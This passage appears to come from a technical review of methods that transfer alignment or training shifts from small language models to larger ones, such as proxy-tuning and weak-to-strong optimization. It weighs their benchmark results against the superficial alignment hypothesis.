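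GPT-4's factuality judgements are uncertain. On 100 answers, about half of which it had marked as containing an error, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 may well be a better fact-checker than hurried annotators, but the sample is small and the researchers judged the disagreements themselves.

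They also found that the transferred model's predictions were very close to the small aligned model's at most positions in a reply and very different at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the few large changes was to a digit of the calorie count. The two models have the same alignment shift and differ only in pretraining, so the finding shows where a larger pretraining run corrects a small assistant, not how many tokens alignment changes.

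Because the changes are rare, the small aligned model can draft several tokens at a time for the other two models to check in one pass. On the ELI5 questions, this raised the transferred Llama 2 model's speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. The 70B chat model ran at 9.3 tokens per second without drafting, but a small model could draft tokens for it too, so these figures don't show that transfer is faster than running a directly aligned model.

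### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the same formula in 2024 under the name proxy-tuning. They added the shift of Llama-2-7B-chat to the 13B and 70B base models and compared the results with those of the official chat models on standard tests. No model received sample answers in its prompt. The table gives the 70B scores in percent, with the share of the gap closed at both sizes.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B transferred | 70B chat | Share closed, 70B | Share closed, 13B |
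|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 95% |
| School mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 77% |
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 105% |

Liu and colleagues report that transfer closed an average of 88.1% of the gap at 70B and 91.1% at 13B over the five rows. (The rounded scores give about 87% and 92%.) The result was weak in mathematics, where the 70B model gained little more than half as much from transfer as from its own alignment. The 121% in the last row offsets part of that shortfall in the average.

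The averages also look less impressive beside the 7B chat model, which alone would close about 76% of the gap at 70B and 87% at 13B. Transfer raised those figures by about 11 percentage points at 70B and 5 at 13B. Without sample answers, the 70B base model won only 3.7% of comparisons on open-ended instructions, so most of the gap on that test reflects whether a model responds properly at all, which the 7B chat model already does. In mathematics, transfer covered 31% of the distance between the 7B and 70B chat models.

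In written answers to TruthfulQA, the transferred 70B model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and was only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may overwrite some of what a model learned in pretraining. If so, alignment does more than select a format. Some of the extra truthfulness may instead come from caution. When they varied the strength of the shift on the same test, truthfulness kept rising with strength, but informativeness peaked at 0.4 times the normal setting. They think this is probably because a stronger shift makes the model decline to answer more often.

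The tokens that the shift affects most can be found by taking the transferred 13B model's first choice at each position and comparing its probability under that model with its probability under the base model. In mathematics solutions, the probability rose by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it writes the result. On TruthfulQA, the largest rises were for words such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While", and for words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

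Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge. That claim is broader than the superficial alignment hypothesis, which mentions only format. The phrase "common myth" is also part of an answer's content, because it corrects a false belief. The difference between the two sides of an equation may be partly due to how it was measured. Once the left side is written, the base model may already give the correct result a high probability, which leaves little room for an increase.

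### What else a shift can carry

The transfer formula can be applied to a shift produced by any kind of training, and Liu and colleagues also tried it with training that had little to do with conversational style. CodeLlama-7B-Python is Llama-2-7B after extensive further training on computer code. On a test of writing Python functions, its shift closed 71% of the gap between the base model and the code model at 13B, but only 32% at 70B. On a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow, it closed 54% of the gap at 13B and 28% at 70B. In three of these four cases, the 7B code model alone did better than the larger model with the transferred shift.

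On most tests, training that clearly adds knowledge transferred much less well than alignment did. This indirectly supports the hypothesis, since alignment and code training would have transferred more similarly if they changed the model in the same way. Mathematics at 70B falls between the two, at 53%.

Another experiment shows that a shift can transfer factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on news articles retrieved for the questions in a quiz on recent events, which raised its accuracy on the quiz from 28.4% to 37.2%. They then applied the shift to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with private weights and training data ending in September 2021, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small but statistically significant. Because it came from knowledge, a successful transfer does not by itself show that the change was superficial.

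The best-controlled of their tests used fine-tuning on a single task. They trained the 7B, 13B and 70B models, which differed in size and pretraining, on the same data. At 70B, the shift closed 98% of the gap on trivia questions and 76% on school mathematics. In mathematics, the answer format transferred more completely than the accuracy. The training data put four hash signs before each final answer, which a base model would hardly ever do, and more than 99.7% of the transferred models' solutions did the same.

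Ordinary proxy-tuning requires all three models to share a vocabulary. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. They applied the alignment shift from OLMo2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, and the larger model's score on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, even though the base model already had five worked examples in its prompt. They did not test a directly aligned Llama for comparison.

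### Training the large model to reproduce the shift

Zhu and colleagues train the shift into the large model instead of adding it at every token. Their method, weak-to-strong preference optimization, takes a fixed set of replies and adjusts the large model to minimise this loss:

loss = average of (γ × large model's shift − small model's shift)² ÷ length of the reply

Each shift is measured over a whole reply, and the large model's shift is measured from its own starting point. When γ is 1, the loss is zero if the large model shifts exactly as much as the small one did on every reply. When γ is 0.1, the large model has to shift ten times as much for the loss to be zero. The method needs only the small model before and after alignment and some text to compare them on, not pairs of better and worse replies.

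The simplest test was the summary-length one already described, with a target of 20 to 30 tokens. The 7B model roughly matched direct training even when it started from the base model, without the usual supervised fine-tuning. The shift from a 0.5B model also worked. The reward did not depend on accuracy, and some of the summaries were inaccurate. For an article about two teenagers charged with taking vehicles, the transferred model wrote 21 tokens about a burning car that the article did not mention, and the directly trained model invented a damaged helicopter.

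In the second test, the models replied to single requests from Anthropic's dataset, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared their replies with those people had preferred. The 7B model won 38.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 57.8% after direct preference optimization and 61.8% after transfer. Transfer therefore closed 121% of the gap between the first two scores, although the reported margins of 2 to 3 points make the last two hard to tell apart. For a target that combines politeness, refusals and some content, transferring the small model's shift worked at least as well as direct training.

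The paper's main claim comes from the third test, which uses Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The score is how often the judge prefers a model's reply to one from an early version of GPT-4. In this test, the shift came only from preference training, because both the small and large models had already learned to follow instructions.

| Large model | Start | Direct preference training | Transfer | Small model before and after preference training |
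|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 | 0.9 to 2.6 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 | 2.4 to 4.0 (1.5B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 12.6 to 11.2 (1B) |

In the first row, transfer closed 439% of the gap. In the other two rows, this percentage is meaningless because direct training slightly lowered the score.

### Whether transfer amplifies alignment

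Zhu and colleagues describe these results as an amplification of the small model's alignment and acknowledge that they cannot explain it. The superficial alignment hypothesis does not predict it either. If alignment makes the same change at every model size, transfer should at best equal direct training, but in these results it beat direct training several times over.

Some of the effect probably comes from a weak comparison. The researchers tried six settings for direct preference optimization on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and all six made the model worse, so a method could beat this control without amplifying anything. They suspect that the model's developers had already used the same preference data.

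The strength setting, γ, also contributes to the gain. This test used a γ of 0.1, which makes the target shift ten times as large as the small model's. An experiment in an appendix removed the difference in size by having a 7B model learn the shift of its own preference-trained version, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. With γ at 1, the model scored 10.9, close to the 11.2 of the version it was copying. It scored 14.9 with γ at 0.5 and 15.3 with γ at 0.1, so a larger shift in the same direction improves the score even without a difference in size. But the 1.5B model's shift raised the same 7B model's score to 27.7 under that judge, so strength explains only part of the gain.

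Longer replies may also explain part of transfer's advantage over direct training. On AlpacaEval 2, transfer beat direct training of the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B by 18 points in raw win rate and by 13 after a correction for length. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length.

"Amplification" is also a doubtful name because some of the small models had no gain to amplify. Preference training lowered the 1B Llama model's score on Arena-Hard, yet applying its shift to the 8B model raised that model's score by almost nine points. The shift from a Qwen2-0.5B model that had gained nothing from preference training still brought Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 45.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small model may be too limited to benefit from what it has learned, while a larger one can use it. This is plausible and consistent with the idea that a shift records preferences rather than ability. The study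 did not test a shift from an unrelated pair of models, which would have shown whether the shift's content matters.

Zhu and colleagues give only a few lines to the result most relevant to the hypothesis. They took the whole shift from Qwen2-1.5B to its instruct version, instead of only the last stage, and trained it into the 7B base model. The Arena-Hard score rose from 7.7 to 9.3, which closed 5% of the gap to Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score of 39.7. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning supplies knowledge that the shift could not replace.

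That is far below the 97% that Liu and colleagues found for Llama 2 on open-ended instructions. Arena-Hard is a much harder test, and by 2024 Qwen's post-training probably included more than Llama 2's had. The method could also be at fault, because it fits the shift on a fixed set of replies that neither model wrote. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that the Llama 2 figures hold for newer models.

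### Moving the gains of reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning changes models of every size in much the same way. They tested this by adding a small Qwen2.5 model's shift to larger models at full strength. They call the share of the gap closed the recovery rate and report it for six mathematics tests. The table shows the average of those rates.

| Source of the shift | Applied to 7B | Applied to 14B | Applied to 32B |
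|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | – | – | 85% |

(For one test, Minerva, the paper prints a share of 84.1% for the transfer from 1.5B to 32B, but the scores beside it give 32.5%. The table uses the lower figure.)

The shares are high when the two models are close in size, which is good evidence that much of the change carries over. But in both rows with more than one entry, the shares fall as the same shift is applied to larger models. They would stay level if the change did not depend on size. The 1.5B figures are probably all too low because the developers had trained that model with a different prompt, but this problem does not affect the 7B row. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that too large a difference in ability between the models may hinder the transfer.

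As with Llama 2, the small trained model is also a useful baseline. The 32B model with the 7B shift scored 79.0% on MATH-500, while the trained 7B model scored 76.3%. Across the six tests, the 32B model with a transferred shift scored about 3 points higher than the trained 7B or 14B model. Outside this family, the Llama-3.1-8B shift raised the 70B model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on school mathematics but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH-500. There was no directly trained 70B model for comparison.

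A more recent method trains the large model on the shift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the large model writes its own solutions. At each position, the small pair's shift is the reward for each of the large model's most probable next tokens, and a KL penalty keeps the large model near its starting point. Because the large model trains on its own text, the method avoids one weakness of using a fixed set of replies, but the small pair must still score text that it might never write.

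Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 28.5% to 51.3%. Transferring that shift raised the scores of two models that were already better than the small one, a related 7B model (from 56.7% to 63.1%) and Qwen3-4B (from 72.5% to 77.6%). When Feng and colleagues instead trained the 7B model to imitate the trained small model's predictions, its score fell to about 50%. The useful information was therefore in the difference between the small model before and after training, and subtracting the small base model removed much of what would have lowered the larger model's score.

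They also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 7B model for the same number of steps, and transfer gave higher accuracy with less compute. This is a fair comparison of compute, but it does not show how much full training would have improved the 7B model, so the share of that improvement achieved by transfer is unknown. All the large models had already been through post-training, so the experiment transferred one later stage of training, not the step from a base model to an assistant.

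Feng and colleagues have to guess how strongly to apply the shift, because the strength of the small model's KL penalty can't be recovered from the two small models alone. They therefore adjust their own penalty by 1% at each step, raising it when the average reward is positive and lowering it when the average is negative. They also credit each token only with its own shift, ignoring the shifts of later tokens. This shortcut caused the error in the earlier example of the short and long routes.

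*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ran a test similar to the unrelated-pair test that Zhu and colleagues lacked. It trained Qwen3-8B on the differences between pairs of models. In some pairs, one model had been trained for the task, while in four others one model was simply larger. The larger models were better at the task, but the differences due to size alone gave much smaller gains. Two differences of similar magnitude could also have very unequal effects. The gains evidently depend on what the small model learned, and a generic push away from a weaker model does not have the same effect.

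Reasoning gains can also transfer between models through text. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to take turns writing the reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, then pair it with larger models. This helped models from other families too, although the benefits varied with the settings. Like a fixed prompt, the method can work whether or not the models' shifts match, so its results aren't evidence of whether they do.

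### A test on image and video models

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, applied the idea to flow models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, they subtracted a small base model's predicted direction from that of its aligned version and added the difference to the large model's prediction. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right places, the 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The 2.5-billion-parameter aligned model that supplied the difference scored 0.93, and there was no directly aligned large model for comparison. Getting the number and positions of objects right is hardly a matter of style, so this is another case where transfer works even though the change is not superficial.

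### Which experiments can test the hypothesis

Comparing a transferred model only with the large base model shows that the shift is useful. Testing the hypothesis also requires comparing the transferred model with the large model's own alignment and with a good fixed prompt. The small aligned model is worth including too, since it sometimes accounts for most of the score.

| Study | Large model's own alignment | Small aligned model alone | Prompt-only baseline |
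|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, with a smaller substitute for Llama 1 | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, except for GPT-3.5 | Yes | No |
| Hayase and colleagues | No | Yes | For mathematics only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | For Qwen mathematics only | For the 7B and 14B sources | No |
| Feng and colleagues | For a limited number of steps | Yes | No |
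| Xie and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

Only Chen and colleagues' transfer from 7B to 13B has all three, and it moved only part of the shift. Liu and colleagues note that a carefully written prompt can come surprisingly close to instruction tuning, but they object that such prompts are long and slow the model down. That is a practical reason to prefer transfer if running two extra 7B models for every token takes less compute than reading a prompt of about a thousand tokens, but the comparison is still needed.

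Comparing the two Llama 2 studies can partly fill the gap, because they report identical mathematics scores for the 13B base and chat models. The whole 7B shift brought the 13B base model to 26.4%, while URIAL's prompt and Chen and colleagues' map from the 7B model both left it under 18%. The whole shift even beat the linear correction trained on the 13B model itself, which reached 22.6%. It therefore seems to carry something useful for mathematics that neither a general prompt nor a simple change of style supplies. This is some evidence for transfer and against the hypothesis, at least in the form that equates alignment with style. However, a prompt with worked mathematics examples might have done better than URIAL's.

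Even a full set of controls would only compare scores, and two models can reach similar scores through different changes. The TruthfulQA results at 70B suggest that this happens. The transferred model wrote true and informative answers more often than the 70B chat model (85.1% against 79.6%), but it was worse at picking the true answer from a list (59.2% against 68.3%). A weaker copy of the large model's own alignment should have scored lower on both, so the small model's shift appears to have produced a different assistant.
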